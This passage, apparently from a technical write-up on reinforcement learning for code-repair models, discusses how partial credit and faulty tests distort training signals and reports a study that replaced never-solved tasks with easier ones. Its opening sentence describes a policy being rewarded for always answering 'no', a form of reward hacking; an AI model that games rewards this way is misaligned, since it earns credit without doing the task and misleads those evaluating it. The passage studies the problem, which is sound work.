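Even this small partial credit could strongly reinforce a program that always answers "no", if no other attempt in its group scores higher.

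Another remedy is to drop tasks that the model never solves, many of which aren't hard. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 74% of the never-solved tasks in their original training set had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. Replacing the never-solved tasks with easier ones raised the share of groups that gave the policy a learning signal from 62% to 71%. The trained models did no better on average, and about a fifth of the groups that gave a signal still came from tasks with faulty tests.
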